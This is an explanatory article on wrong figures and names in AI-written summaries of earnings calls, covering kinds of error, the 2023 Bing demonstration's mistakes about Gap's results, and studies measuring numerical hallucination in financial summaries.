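# Wrong figures and names in AI summaries of earnings calls: kinds of error and automated checks

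## What an earnings call contains and how a summary of it can go wrong

An earnings call is a conference call on which a company's managers present quarterly or annual results and answer analysts' questions. Most large listed companies in the United States hold one every quarter, and several websites publish the transcripts. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now condense those transcripts into summaries of a few lines or paragraphs. Some summaries contain wrong figures or names. A model may invent an amount that nobody mentioned. It may also attach a real amount to the wrong measure, period or company, and searching the transcript for the amount won't reveal that error.

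### The parts of a call

In the prepared remarks, the chief executive and the chief financial officer (CFO) go through the results and describe the state of the business. Analysts from banks and investment firms then question the managers in a question-and-answer session (Q&A). *SAE-FiRE* (2025), a paper on predicting companies' earnings, lists two other, shorter sections: an introduction, in which an operator explains the logistics and a company host presents the speakers, and closing remarks. The host also refers listeners to the earnings release, a written statement of the results that the company has already posted.

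*FinCall-Surprise* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,688 calls that US companies held from 2019 to 2021. The recordings average about an hour, and the transcripts average about 8,600 words, with a range of 752 to 57,485. Managers' speeches make up only about 3,000 words of a typical call on annual results, according to *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025). The two samples are different, but together they suggest that the Q&A is usually the longer part. Tesla's call for the third quarter of 2024, an example in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026), had 29 minutes of presentation followed by 43 minutes of questions.

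Pronk, Matsumoto and Roelofsen (2011), in *What Makes Conference Calls Useful?*, compared the prepared remarks with the Q&A in more than 10,000 transcripts. Both added information to the press release, and the Q&A added relatively more. A summary of only the prepared remarks is easier to get right, but it leaves out much of what investors learn from the call.

### Who reads the summaries

The first readers of these summaries were professionals. In January 2024, Bloomberg added summaries written by a language model to its Terminal, a data service for the finance industry. Bloomberg's Andrew Skala told Tech Brew that the company shows the summaries only next to the transcripts, so that clients can go from a summary to the passage behind it (*Bloomberg's new AI tool aims to cut the drudge work*, 2024). Anju Kambadur, Bloomberg's head of AI engineering, thought questions about a number, such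 as the revenue, were slightly easier than others and called them "table stakes". Estrada (2025) reported in *How AI is changing earnings call analysis—and stock picks* that by September 2025 analysts and investors were increasingly using generative AI to review calls.

The public has similar tools. In late October 2025 Google Finance, a free website, launched an earnings page for each company with live audio of the call, a transcript and a box of AI-written "insights" (Dunnette, 2025, *Google Finance adds AI features for research, earnings and more*). The box draws on news reports and analysts' reactions, so it covers more than the call. Casual readers are probably less likely than analysts to check a figure against the transcript.

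It is uncertain whether the summaries have improved analysts' forecasts. *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?* (Ko, Gao and Leung, 2026) compares forecasts from before and after Bloomberg introduced its tool. Analysts' average forecast became less accurate and their individual forecasts spread further apart, especially for large companies. These findings are preliminary, and wrong figures may not be the cause, because analysts who read less of each call might forecast worse even from accurate summaries.

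### Several figures for one measure

A single sentence on an earnings call can contain many numbers. On its call for the third quarter of 2024, JPMorgan Chase reported in one sentence a net income of $12.9 billion, earnings per share of $4.37, revenue of $43.3 billion and a 19% return on tangible common equity. *Effective Performance Measurement* (Aavang, Tjalk-Bøggild and colleagues, 2026) quotes this sentence and studies how well software can pick performance measures out of calls. For the study, a finance expert marked up ten complete transcripts and connected the measures and their values into 934 groups, or about 93 per call.

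JPMorgan's sentence is fairly safe to summarise because its four figures belong to four different measures. The risk is greater where several figures share a name, most often earnings per share (EPS), which is profit divided by the number of shares. Deloitte's *On the Radar*, a guide to the US rules, distinguishes two versions that listed companies must show with equal prominence. Basic EPS uses the average number of shares outstanding during the period. Diluted EPS also counts shares that could be issued, for example to employees who hold stock options. If a company earns $100 million and has 95 million shares, and options could add another 5 million, its basic EPS is $1.05 and its diluted EPS is $1.00, ignoring the finer rules.

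Both figures follow US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Many companies also report an adjusted, or non-GAAP, figure, which leaves out items that management selects. If the company above had paid $20 million to close a factory and excluded that cost, its adjusted diluted EPS would be $1.20. It could then truthfully report three different EPS figures for the same quarter.

Earnings can differ greatly between accounting bases. Alphabet's EPS for the second quarter of 2026 was $9.11, while analysts had expected $2.88. The financial data company FactSet (2026) pointed out that the higher number was a GAAP figure and included a $98 billion gain. Someone who reads either number in a summary without its basis learns little about how Alphabet's business did.

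The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Part 244 — Regulation G* (2003) requires a company that publishes an adjusted measure to give the closest GAAP measure too and show how to get from one to the other. The SEC staff's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021) adds that companies do not all calculate adjusted measures in the same way, and that one without a clear label could mislead investors. The regulation binds only the company and anyone acting on its behalf, so it does not cover an unconnected website whose summarizing software drops the word "adjusted". For figures that managers speak aloud, the company may put the GAAP counterpart on its website if it announces the location on the call, so a transcript can contain an adjusted figure with no GAAP figure to compare it with.

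Periods cause the same difficulty. Managers compare the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, give totals for the year to date, and often give guidance, a forecast for a coming period. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, counted 110 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that had issued guidance on earnings per share for the first quarter of 2026. Guidance is often a range, and it may be for the next quarter, the full year or a date several years away.

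Dave Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, combined two of these in a remark on a 2023 call. He said the company still planned to keep free cash flow within its guidance range for the year and to reach its $10 billion target "by 2025 and 2026". (Free cash flow is usually the cash from a company's operations minus its spending on buildings and equipment.) The only amount in the sentence belongs to the later years, and Calhoun did not repeat the range for the current one. Aavang and colleagues asked four language models to extract each measure and its value from calls. Gemma 3 and Gemini 3 Pro linked the $10 billion to 2025 and 2026. Llama 3.3 extracted the amount and the measure but did not connect them. Qwen3 linked the $10 billion to the current year's guidance range. The models were not asked to summarise, but a summary with Qwen3's mistake would lead investors to expect $10 billion years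 too early.

### Faithful and correct

A summary's source is the document it was made from, which for a call is usually the transcript. An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary expresses the content in new wording. Copying keeps each figure next to the speaker's words, but a sentence such as "that was up 8%" means little without the sentences around it. Rewording makes the text shorter and more readable, but it can also change a number or pair it with the wrong noun.

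Journalists' summaries of calls tend to combine the two methods. *ECTSum* (Mukherjee, Bohra and colleagues, 2022) pairs the prepared remarks of 2,425 calls with short bullet points from the news agency Reuters. The Reuters writers seem to have selected the important passages and then compressed them, reducing about 2,900 words to about 50. One bullet for Apple's second quarter of 2022 gives earnings per share of $1.52 without labelling the figure basic or diluted, so people also drop qualifiers when space is short. Researchers often use a human-written text like this as a reference, which is a separate text or dataset that they compare with a model's summary.

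A statement in a summary is faithful if it agrees with the source, and correct if it agrees with the company's official figures. Usually the two go together. An exception occurred in 2024, when Lyft, a ride-hailing company, issued an earnings release that gave the expansion of a profit margin as 500 basis points (five percentage points) instead of 50. Lyft's market value rose by more than $3 billion after the release and fell by about as much once the company corrected the figure on the call. A summary that repeated the 500 would have been faithful to the release but incorrect.

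The call itself could also mislead a summariser, as Aavang and colleagues show. Lyft's CFO, Erin Brewer, gave the figure of 50 in the prepared remarks without making clear that it was a correction. In the Q&A, the analyst Nikhil Devnani mentioned both numbers and asked which was right, and Brewer confirmed the 50. The transcript therefore contains the number 500 only because Devnani questioned it. Transcripts can also contain errors, for instance when software transcribes a number incorrectly, and a faithful summary will repeat them.

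Hallucination is the common word for unfaithful content, meaning anything in a summary that the source contradicts or does not support. It includes both invented amounts and context mismatches, where the summary attaches a number from the source to the wrong measure, period or company.

### An invented example

The following transcript is invented, as are the three companies in it and all of their figures.

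> "Northfield's second-quarter revenue was $412.6 million, against $382.0 million a year ago. Diluted EPS was $1.04, and adjusted diluted EPS was $1.21. We expect full-year adjusted EPS of $4.80 to $5.00. We bought Halden from Brandt."

The table gives seven lines, also invented, that a summary of this transcript might contain. Six are wrong. The last column shows what a program finds when it searches the transcript for each numeral in the line, without its dollar sign or unit.

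| Line | Summary | Fault | Search for the numeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Operating cash flow was $96 million. | Fabricated: nobody mentioned cash flow | Catches the error |
| B | Adjusted EPS was $1.04. | Wrong basis: $1.04 is the GAAP figure, and the adjusted one is $1.21 | Misses it |
| C | Northfield expects third-quarter adjusted EPS of $4.80 to $5.00. | Wrong period: the forecast is for the full year | Misses it |
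| D | Revenue was $412.6 billion. | Wrong unit: millions, not billions | Misses it |
| E | Revenue rose by $36 million. | Wrong arithmetic: it rose by $30.6 million | Catches the error |
| F | Brandt bought Halden. | Wrong company: Northfield was the buyer and Brandt the seller | Misses it |
| G | Revenue was about $0.41 billion. | None: the figure is correct but reformatted | Raises a false alarm |

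The search catches two of the six errors. It also raises one false alarm, meaning that it flags a correct statement as wrong. The search works best on errors like line A, because 96 appears nowhere in the transcript. If Northfield's accounts later showed an operating cash flow of exactly $96 million, the line would be correct by luck but still unfaithful to the transcript.

Line E is a less convincing success. The program flags 36 because the number is missing from the transcript, not because the subtraction is wrong. The right answer, 30.6, is missing too, so the program would also flag a correct version of the line. To tell the correct version from the incorrect one, it would have to work out which figures the line compares and redo the subtraction.

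Lines D and G have a fairly simple remedy. If the program searches for the amount together with its unit, it finds no "$412.6 billion" and catches D. If it also converts amounts to a common unit and allows for rounding, it accepts G. Aavang and colleagues allow a difference of 1% when they match values from different models, and $410 million is within 1% of $412.6 million. With that allowance, however, the program would also wrongly accept an adjusted EPS of $1.22 in place of $1.21.

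None of this helps with B or C, which are context mismatches. Their amounts appear in the transcript with the same digits and units. An attentive reader might still suspect C, because it has Northfield earning about four times as much as in the previous quarter. B looks ordinary but understates adjusted EPS by 17 cents. Line F has no numeral to search for, and a search for its two names would find both in the transcript.

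## Microsoft's 2023 demonstration: a chatbot summarises Gap's quarterly results

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft showed reporters a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. During the demonstration, the chatbot summarised the quarterly results of the clothing retailer Gap and compared them with those of a competitor, Lululemon. Many of the figures were wrong, and most of the wrong ones appeared nowhere in the companies' documents. Those documents were earnings releases, which are probably an easier source than call transcripts because they label their figures and repeat many of them in tables.

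The chatbot ran on a model from early 2023, so its mistakes are not evidence about current models. Later sections cover the error rates of current models. The case is still worth following figure by figure because anyone can compare the chatbot's answers with the two public releases.

### The demonstration

In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) advertised summaries of company results as one use of the chatbot, suggesting that users ask for the main points of a long financial report and then for a table comparing the company with a competitor. The chatbot's model came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft described it as more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search.

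Yusuf Mehdi, a marketing executive at Microsoft, followed that suggestion almost exactly. He went to Gap's investor website and asked the chatbot for the "key takeaways" from the company's latest earnings release, then for a table comparing Gap with Lululemon. "Look how amazing this is," he said of the result, according to a CNBC report in the *South Western Times*, *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*. The answers were genuine, but Mehdi told the audience that Microsoft had recorded the searches the day before, as Kniskern noted in *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*. Microsoft therefore had at least some time to check the answers.

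The release, from Gap Inc. (2022), covers the third quarter of the company's 2022 financial year. In that quarter, Gap took $53 million in impairment charges (reductions in the recorded value of assets) on Yeezy Gap, a clothing line it was discontinuing, and made an $83 million gain on the sale of a distribution centre in the United Kingdom. Gap's adjusted figures exclude these unusual items where they apply, so the release gives two versions of each main profit measure.

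### The errors

The table compares the chatbot's answers with the releases from Gap and Lululemon (2022). Gross margin is the share of sales left after the cost of the goods, and operating margin is the share left after running costs are also deducted. The last column shows the result of a simple automated search of the relevant company's release. The search looks for the complete figure, including its dollar or percent sign and any word such as "billion", and does not convert units or allow for rounding.

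| Measure | Chatbot's answer | Company's release | Kind of error | Number search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% reported) | Wrong basis | Misses it |
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% reported) | Number not in the release | Catches it |
| Gap, adjusted diluted EPS | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 reported) | Number not in the release | Catches it |
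| Gap, sales outlook | Full-year growth in the low double digits | Possible fall in the mid-single digits in the fourth quarter | Wrong direction and period | Misses it: no numeral |
| Gap, full-year operating margin | About 7% | No forecast | Unsupported forecast | Catches it |
| Gap, full-year diluted EPS | $1.60 to $1.75 | No forecast | Unsupported forecast | Catches it |
| Gap, cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million | Wrong amount | Catches it |
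| Gap, inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion | Wrong amount | Catches it |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% | Number not in the release | Catches it |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% | Number not in the release | Catches it |
| Lululemon, diluted EPS | $1.65 | $2.00 | Number not in the release | Catches it |

The chatbot got some figures right, including Gap's net sales ($4.04 billion, up 2% from a year earlier) and Lululemon's cash and inventory. But its cash and inventory figures for Gap were wrong, so its comparison of the two companies was of little use. Its table showed Gap with four times as much cash as Lululemon and only slightly more inventory, when Gap actually had about twice as much cash and 75% more inventory.

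### What a number search would have caught

The search catches nine of the eleven errors, a much better result than in the invented Northfield example, because most of the chatbot's wrong figures were not in the releases. It misses the 37.4% gross margin, which is a context mismatch. Gap's release gives the reported and adjusted margins in one sentence, and the chatbot described the reported margin as the adjusted one.

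The sales outlook contains no digits to search for, but simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. According to the tables in Gap Inc.'s full release (2022), net sales for the first three quarters were $11.4 billion, down 6% from the year before. For full-year sales to grow by even 10%, fourth-quarter sales would have had to rise by more than half.

The count of nine depends on how the program searches. If it matches parts of numbers, it finds "7%" at the end of "38.7%" and passes the invented margin forecast. If it converts units and allows a difference of 1%, it also passes both wrong balance-sheet amounts. The summary's $1.4 billion of cash is close to Gap's $1,410 million of "other current assets" a year earlier. Its $1.9 billion of inventory is close to the $1,899 million of US sales by Gap's Old Navy brand in the same quarter of 2021. A long release with tables contains hundreds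 of numbers, so a tolerant search will match some wrong figures by chance.

Searching the two releases together causes a similar problem. The chatbot's figure for Gap's inventory was the same as Lululemon's revenue, $1.9 billion, so even an exact search would find it in Lululemon's release. A program that checks a comparison needs to track which company each number belongs to.

### Where the wrong figures may have come from

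The 5.9% operating margin may come from an incomplete adjustment rather than being invented. Adding the $53 million in impairment charges back to Gap's reported operating income of $186 million gives $239 million, which is 5.9% of net sales. Gap's own adjusted margin is lower because it also removes the $83 million gain. The match could be a coincidence, and the chatbot's answer also mentioned restructuring costs, which Gap did not adjust for that quarter. Either way, if the answer had described 5.9% as the margin before impairment charges, it would have been correct, and the search would have raised a false alarm.

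The EPS of $0.42 is harder to explain. The chatbot described it as adjusted for tax as well as for the other items. Gap's adjusted EPS of $0.71 included a tax benefit of about $0.33, without which it would have been about $0.38.

The chatbot wrote that Gap had reaffirmed its guidance for the year, but CNBC pointed out that the company had withdrawn it in August 2022. The summary's EPS range of $1.60 to $1.75 is identical to one that Gap Inc. (2021) issued in May 2021 for adjusted EPS in the 2021 financial year. The operating margin forecast of about 7% matches one for the same year that Gap Inc. (2021) issued that August. By then the company had raised its EPS range, so the two figures come from different releases.

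No one has proven that the model took the numbers from either release. If it did, the error was a context mismatch across documents, because the model attached real forecasts to the wrong year. A program that searched all of Gap's past releases, instead of only the one being summarised, would have found both forecasts and accepted them.

### How the errors came to light

The errors went largely unnoticed for six days. On 13 February Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher who studies search engines, published a detailed list of them in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) on dkb.blog. He told CNBC that he came across the mistakes while writing a comparison of Microsoft's demonstration with one by Google. Other people also found errors in the demonstration, and one of them accused Brereton of plagiarism, which he denied.

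Brereton considered the Gap summary the worst part of the demonstration. He also found mistakes in the chatbot's answers about vacuum cleaners and nightlife in Mexico City, but had no complaint about the first three queries. He examined a handful of answers that Microsoft chose for a launch, which is too few to estimate an error rate even for the model of the time.

Brereton opened the releases and compared the figures one by one. This takes little specialist knowledge, but mistakes are easy to make. He wrote that Gap's merchandise margin, a narrower measure than gross margin, had fallen by 480 basis points after adjustment for the impairment charge, and he counted the chatbot's figure of 370 as an error. According to the release, however, the fall was 480 basis points as reported and 370 as adjusted. The chatbot had therefore given the adjusted figure, although its answer did not make the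 basis clear.

Two news reports made a different mistake by using figures from the wrong period. CNBC gave Lululemon's adjusted EPS as $1.62. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) gave the company's adjusted operating margin as 19.4%. Both figures are in Lululemon's release, but they are for the third quarter of 2021. The release has no adjusted version of either measure for the third quarter of 2022. A number search would have missed all three of these human mistakes.

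The public reaction was milder than to a mistake by Google a few days before. Google's chatbot, Bard, had given a wrong answer about a space telescope in promotional material, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion after the error became known. Kelly reports in *Microsoft’s Bing AI demo called out for several errors* that Microsoft's shares hardly moved on the day after Brereton's post.

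### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft did not dispute the findings. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had analysed the report, that it expected mistakes during the preview period, and that feedback would help the models improve. Mehdi had said at the launch that Bing would make some mistakes, and Microsoft had added a feedback button for that reason.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft gave a more specific response in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on lessons from the first week. It planned to send the model four times as much "grounding data" for questions that need direct factual answers, such as numbers from financial reports. Grounding data is text that the search engine retrieves and passes to the model along with the user's question. If the model had received only parts of Gap's release, more text could have supplied the missing figures. It would not necessarily have prevented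 the error in gross margin, since the model evidently had the 37.4% and mislabelled it. The post reported no test of whether the change worked.

Kelly describes a similar failure that week, when CNN tested Bing by asking for the fourth-quarter results of Meta, the owner of Facebook. The answer cited the press release but gave revenue of $34.12 billion instead of $32.17 billion. It also reported that revenue had risen from the year before, although it had actually fallen.

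### Corrections of published summaries in 2025

Besides the summaries of earnings calls described in the previous section, Bloomberg publishes AI summaries of its own news articles. It had to correct at least three dozen of these in the first three months of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). In one case, the article correctly reported that President Trump could announce US car tariffs that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs.

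The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 articles from which Bloomberg had removed the summary after publication. One of these summaries had wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Such errors, which give a real event the wrong date or a real organisation the wrong position, resemble those in earnings summaries but do not involve earnings figures.

Bloomberg told the New York Times that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards. This is the company's own figure, and it counts whole summaries, not the individual numbers and names in them. Public corrections are also a poor guide to how often earnings summaries contain errors, because someone must first notice an error, and a data provider may then correct it without announcing it.

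## Counting the numerical errors in model-written summaries

In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) checked every number in 60 summaries written by three language models from 2023. Between 4% and 6.5% of the numbers were hallucinations, and the most common kind was context mismatch.

The study used annual reports rather than earnings calls, and all three models it tested are now obsolete. Its error rates are therefore out of date, but its four kinds of error can also occur in summaries of calls. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of how well newer models handle financial figures.

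### The reports and the summaries

The researchers picked 1,000 annual reports at random from the SEC's database and took the management discussion from each, in which a company's managers explain the year's results. This section averages more than 17,000 words, about twice the length of a call transcript, and contains almost 500 numbers. About 60% of those numbers appear only in tables, which calls don't have.

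Five models summarised the reports. GPT-3.5 could process only about 5,000 words of each report, and 831 of its 1,000 summaries contained no numbers. A model from Cohere failed to produce a summary for nearly half of the reports. Cao and colleagues therefore concentrated on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1 and on OpenAI's GPT-4. The two Claude models wrote about 225 words per report and included 11 or 12 numbers, while GPT-4 wrote about 420 words and included only six.

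GPT-3.5's summaries show a weakness in measuring errors per number. A summary with no figures has no wrong ones, even if it contains little information useful to an investor.

### How the checking worked

The lead author did all the checking, on summaries of 20 reports for each of the three models. The procedure for each number had four steps:

1. Collect every sentence in the report that contains the number, including other formats such as "1M" for 1,000,000.
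2. Read those sentences. If one of them uses the number in the same way as the summary, the number passes.
3. If none does, search the rest of the report for support. If there is some, record the passage and pass the number.
4. If there is no support anywhere, assign the number to one of four kinds of hallucination and write down the reason.

In the second step, a person reads the words around the number, which a simple number search does not do. Cao and colleagues tried using GPT-4 for this step, but it had trouble interpreting the statements accurately. Only one person did the reading, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed.

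### Four kinds of error

A fabricated number has no counterpart in the report. One summary gave a company's net income as $39 million for 2018 and $33 million for 2017, and the checker found no source for the figures.

An arithmetic error is a wrong calculation from numbers in the report. One summary gave a company's unsecured term loans as $600 million. The report listed two such loans, of $300 million and $250 million, which add up to $550 million.

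Rounding errors are usually much smaller. Cao and colleagues give the example of a summary that mentioned a $191 million impairment charge on a line of speakers and receivers and a $144 million impairment of intangible assets. They compare the summary with the report's entry for intangible assets, but the speaker and receiver charge shows how small the error can be. The company is apparently Knowles, whose earnings release gave that charge as $191.5 million. This would normally be rounded up to $192 million, but few investors would be misled by $191 million.

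In a context mismatch, a number in the summary also appears in the report but refers to something else there. Cao and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a $75 million profit becoming a $75 million debt. Their example from an actual summary is less convincing. In that summary, a company's marketplace subscriptions "represented 89% of 2018 revenue", while the report gave 89% for both 2018 and 2017. The summary left out 2017, but its figure for 2018 was correct. If the checker was equally strict elsewhere, some of the other mismatches may also be omissions.

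The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all the numbers checked. Cao and colleagues published the percentages, and the counts in brackets are the whole numbers that fit them.

| Kind of error | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | 0.81% (2) | 0.79% (2) | 0% (0) |
| Arithmetic error | 1.21% (3) | 0.40% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Rounding error | 0.40% (1) | 1.19% (3) | 1.64% (2) |
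| Context mismatch | 2.43% (6) | 1.59% (4) | 3.28% (4) |
| Sum of the four kinds | 4.85% (12) | 3.97% (10) | 4.92% (6) |
| Total stated in the paper | 6.48% (16) | 3.97% (10) | 5.74% (7) |
| Numbers checked | (247) | (252) | (122) |

### How firm the percentages are

The counts are small. Claude 2.1 made four context mismatches and three rounding errors, so a different decision about one number could have produced a tie. The evidence that context mismatch is the most common error is stronger for all the models combined, where it accounts for 14 of the 28 errors whose kind is known.

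The breakdown into four kinds of error leaves out four of the errors in Claude 2.0's stated total and one in GPT-4's. If all four of Claude 2.0's missing errors were fabricated numbers, fabrication would be as common as context mismatch for that model. The gap affects the overall rate less. Across the three models, the rate is 5.3% with the missing errors included and 4.5% without them, which agrees with the paper's "about 5%".

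The ranking of the models is also uncertain. By a standard statistical calculation, seven errors in 122 numbers are compatible with an underlying error rate of about 3% to 11%. The range for Claude 2.1 is about 2% to 7%, so the two largely overlap. Errors in the same summary may be related, which would make both ranges wider.

Counting errors per summary changes the models' ranking. GPT-4 averaged 0.35 wrong numbers per summary, Claude 2.1 averaged 0.5 and Claude 2.0 averaged 0.8. GPT-4 did best by this measure because it used about half as many numbers as the Claude models. The rate per number matters more to someone who copies a single figure into a spreadsheet, and the rate per summary matters more to someone who relies on the whole summary.

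### Correct numbers that are not in the report

About 24% of the numbers in the Claude models' summaries did not appear in the report. Far fewer were hallucinations, because a number can be missing from the source and still be right. Cao and colleagues examined such numbers from Claude 2.0 and found that 86% came from simple operations such as rounding, subtraction or calculating a rate of change. In one summary, cash from operations fell to $209 million from $389 million, rounded from the report's $209.1 million and $389.0 million.

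The 86% may rest on few cases, since 19 out of 22 would give the published figure of 86.36%. It also includes any operations that the model got wrong. Even so, it explains why a strict search of the source does badly on this kind of summary. Claude 2.0's summaries contained an average of 2.7 numbers that were not in the report. The hand-checked sample had 16 errors in 20 summaries, but six were context mismatches, which by definition use numbers that are in the report. A search could therefore catch at most ten errors, or an average of one for every two summaries. If the sample was typical, a search would raise at least two false alarms per summary and miss context mismatches, the most common kind of error.

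The same problem affects number precision, the share of a summary's numbers that also appear in the source. A correctly rounded number can lower the score because the source may contain only the unrounded figure.

Cao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 avoided fabrication and arithmetic errors because its summaries were largely extractive, with most of their numbers copied directly. The numbers support this explanation, since only 8% of those in GPT-4's summaries were missing from the report. The sentences are weaker evidence for it. About 32% of them were close to verbatim copies of a sentence in the report, much the same as for Claude 2.0 and fewer than for Claude 2.1. GPT-4 seems to have reworded the text as freely as the others but calculated less. Copying did not prevent context mismatches, which made up four of its six classified errors.

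### Prompts that ask for numbers

The basic prompt asked only for a summary. Cao and colleagues also tried four longer prompts to get more figures out of GPT-4. Asking for specific numeric values raised the average from about 6 numbers per summary to 14. Asking for the numbers in the tables raised it to only 9, and hardly any of those came from tables alone. Asking for both raised it to 19, but 17% of those numbers were not in the report. Summaries with more figures therefore also contained more calculated ones, and gave a checker more to verify.

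The fourth prompt divided the task into five steps, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 was instructed to use only numbers that were stated in the report or that it had calculated and verified step by step, to round them correctly, and to give each one its context from the report. Its summaries then contained an average of 11 numbers each, and the share of numbers found only in tables rose from 5% to 19%.

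Cao and colleagues checked samples of ten summaries to see whether the step-by-step prompt also reduced errors. GPT-4 produced many fewer hallucinations with it than with the basic prompt, but Claude 2.1 did not improve. Ten basic GPT-4 summaries contain about 60 numbers, of which only three or four would be wrong at the rate in the table, so GPT-4's improvement could easily be chance.

### Recovering hidden values from annual reports

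A later test does not need a person to check each number. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took sentences from annual reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024 and hid one value in each. A model received the sentence, the sentences around it and the report's tables, and had to fill in the blank. A program then checked the model's answer against the company's own figure, after converting units and rounding both to the precision of the less precise one, so "$1.23 billion" matched "$1,230 million".

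The main test has 2,406 values from 453 companies, at four levels of difficulty:

- A direct lookup copies a single cell from a table.
- A comparative calculation uses one measure in different periods or categories, as in a growth rate.
- A bivariate calculation combines two measures, as in a profit margin.
- A multivariate calculation uses three or more measures or several steps.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 16 models, with the number of values at each level.

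| Model | Lookup (1,606) | Comparative (635) | Bivariate (135) | Multivariate (10) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.7 | 89.0 | 80.7 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 | 37.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracies at the four levels imply an overall score of about 92%, not the published 95.6%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The overall scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 match their accuracies at the four levels. Claude's apparent lead over Gemini may therefore result from an error in the table.

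The multivariate scores are based on ten values, so each answer changes a score by ten percentage points. The two best models scored 80% and 90%, and only weaker models scored near zero. *FinVerBench* (2026), a paper on finding errors in financial statements, incorrectly cites FAITH as evidence that top models fall to nearly 0% on such calculations.

One of the hardest values was the price that a property fund paid for a 90% share of a venture. The venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million, partly with borrowed money. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a table of the fund's investments to work out that the venture owed nearly $40 million. It subtracted the debt, took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million and got the correct answer, $20.2 million. In a summary, $55.9 million would look plausible because it follows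 from two figures in the same sentence.

Weaker models often made a much simpler mistake, finding the right digits but leaving out the scale. They answered "$150" instead of "$150 million", the same kind of error as line D in the Northfield example. Correcting this error would raise Llama 3.3's score from 37.0% to 57.7%. The error may also explain why Llama did better on ratios than on lookups, since percentages don't need a scale word like "million".

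Zhang and colleagues kept a value only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified it as one a reader could work out from the context. This filter probably removed some of the hardest cases, and the same three models were among those tested. In a pilot study, human experts disagreed with the models' unanimous "yes" for 11 of 287 values, so a few of the tested models' errors may be on values that can't be worked out from the context.

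FAITH's task also differs from summarising. In FAITH, the model must supply a specified value, whereas a model writing a summary can leave out a figure that is hard to derive. But the FAITH sentence already names the measure and usually the period. A summarising model must get those right as well, and context mismatches arise when it doesn't.

### Margins, growth rates and EPS

Summaries of earnings calls often contain growth rates and margins that a model could calculate itself. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested this arithmetic separately while building an assistant that answers questions about listed companies. They gave language models short problems that supplied the necessary figures and asked for only a number. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1 or 1% of the right value.

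Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, got 29 of 100 problems right. The results by type of calculation were:

| Calculation | Mistral-7B's correct answers |
|---|---|
| Change from the previous quarter, in percent | 0% |
| Change from the previous year, in percent | 0% |
| Gross margin | 0% |
| Average of three quarters | 17% |
| Net margin | 23% |
| Change in amount | 58% |
| Share of a total | 67% |
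| EPS | 75% |

Some of the wrong answers would change a reader's view of a company's quarter. Mistral-7B gave a fall from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, a decline of 9.4%, as a rise of 6.8%. It also gave a gross margin of 42.6% as 23.9% and an EPS of $3.13 as $0.32.

Ministral 3 8B, a newer model of similar size, solved 72 of the 100 problems. It got the margins and EPS right, but still solved fewer than half of the multi-step percentage changes. Whenever it got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, so −11.3% became 11.3%. A summary with this error would report a decline as growth.

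OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 49 of the 50 problems that Rajpurohit and colleagues gave it, on a setting that allowed very little reasoning. Its one mistake was giving an average as 24.71 instead of 24.05. It outscored Mistral-7B by so much that the small number of problems hardly matters. Simple arithmetic is probably no longer a major source of errors for a capable current model with the right inputs.

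However, the scoring is too lenient to be conclusive for EPS. With an allowance of 0.1, $1.12 would count as correct when the answer was $1.21, and a nine-cent difference can matter to investors.

An ordinary Python program necessarily scored 100%, because the right answers were also computed in Python. Rajpurohit and colleagues' assistant therefore leaves all calculations to code and uses the language model to write the answers and judge the tone of passages from company filings. A program can also check a growth rate in a finished summary by recomputing it.

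### Right arithmetic, wrong company

A correct calculation still gives a wrong answer if it uses another company's figures. Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their assistant how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. Its answer put revenue at $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from the previous quarter and 31.5% from a year earlier. The program had calculated the percentages correctly, but from a sample file on AMD, another chipmaker. The assistant's built-in check passed the answer because every number matched one of the program's calculations. The mistake was in the surrounding software, not the language model, but a reader would still see a context mismatch.

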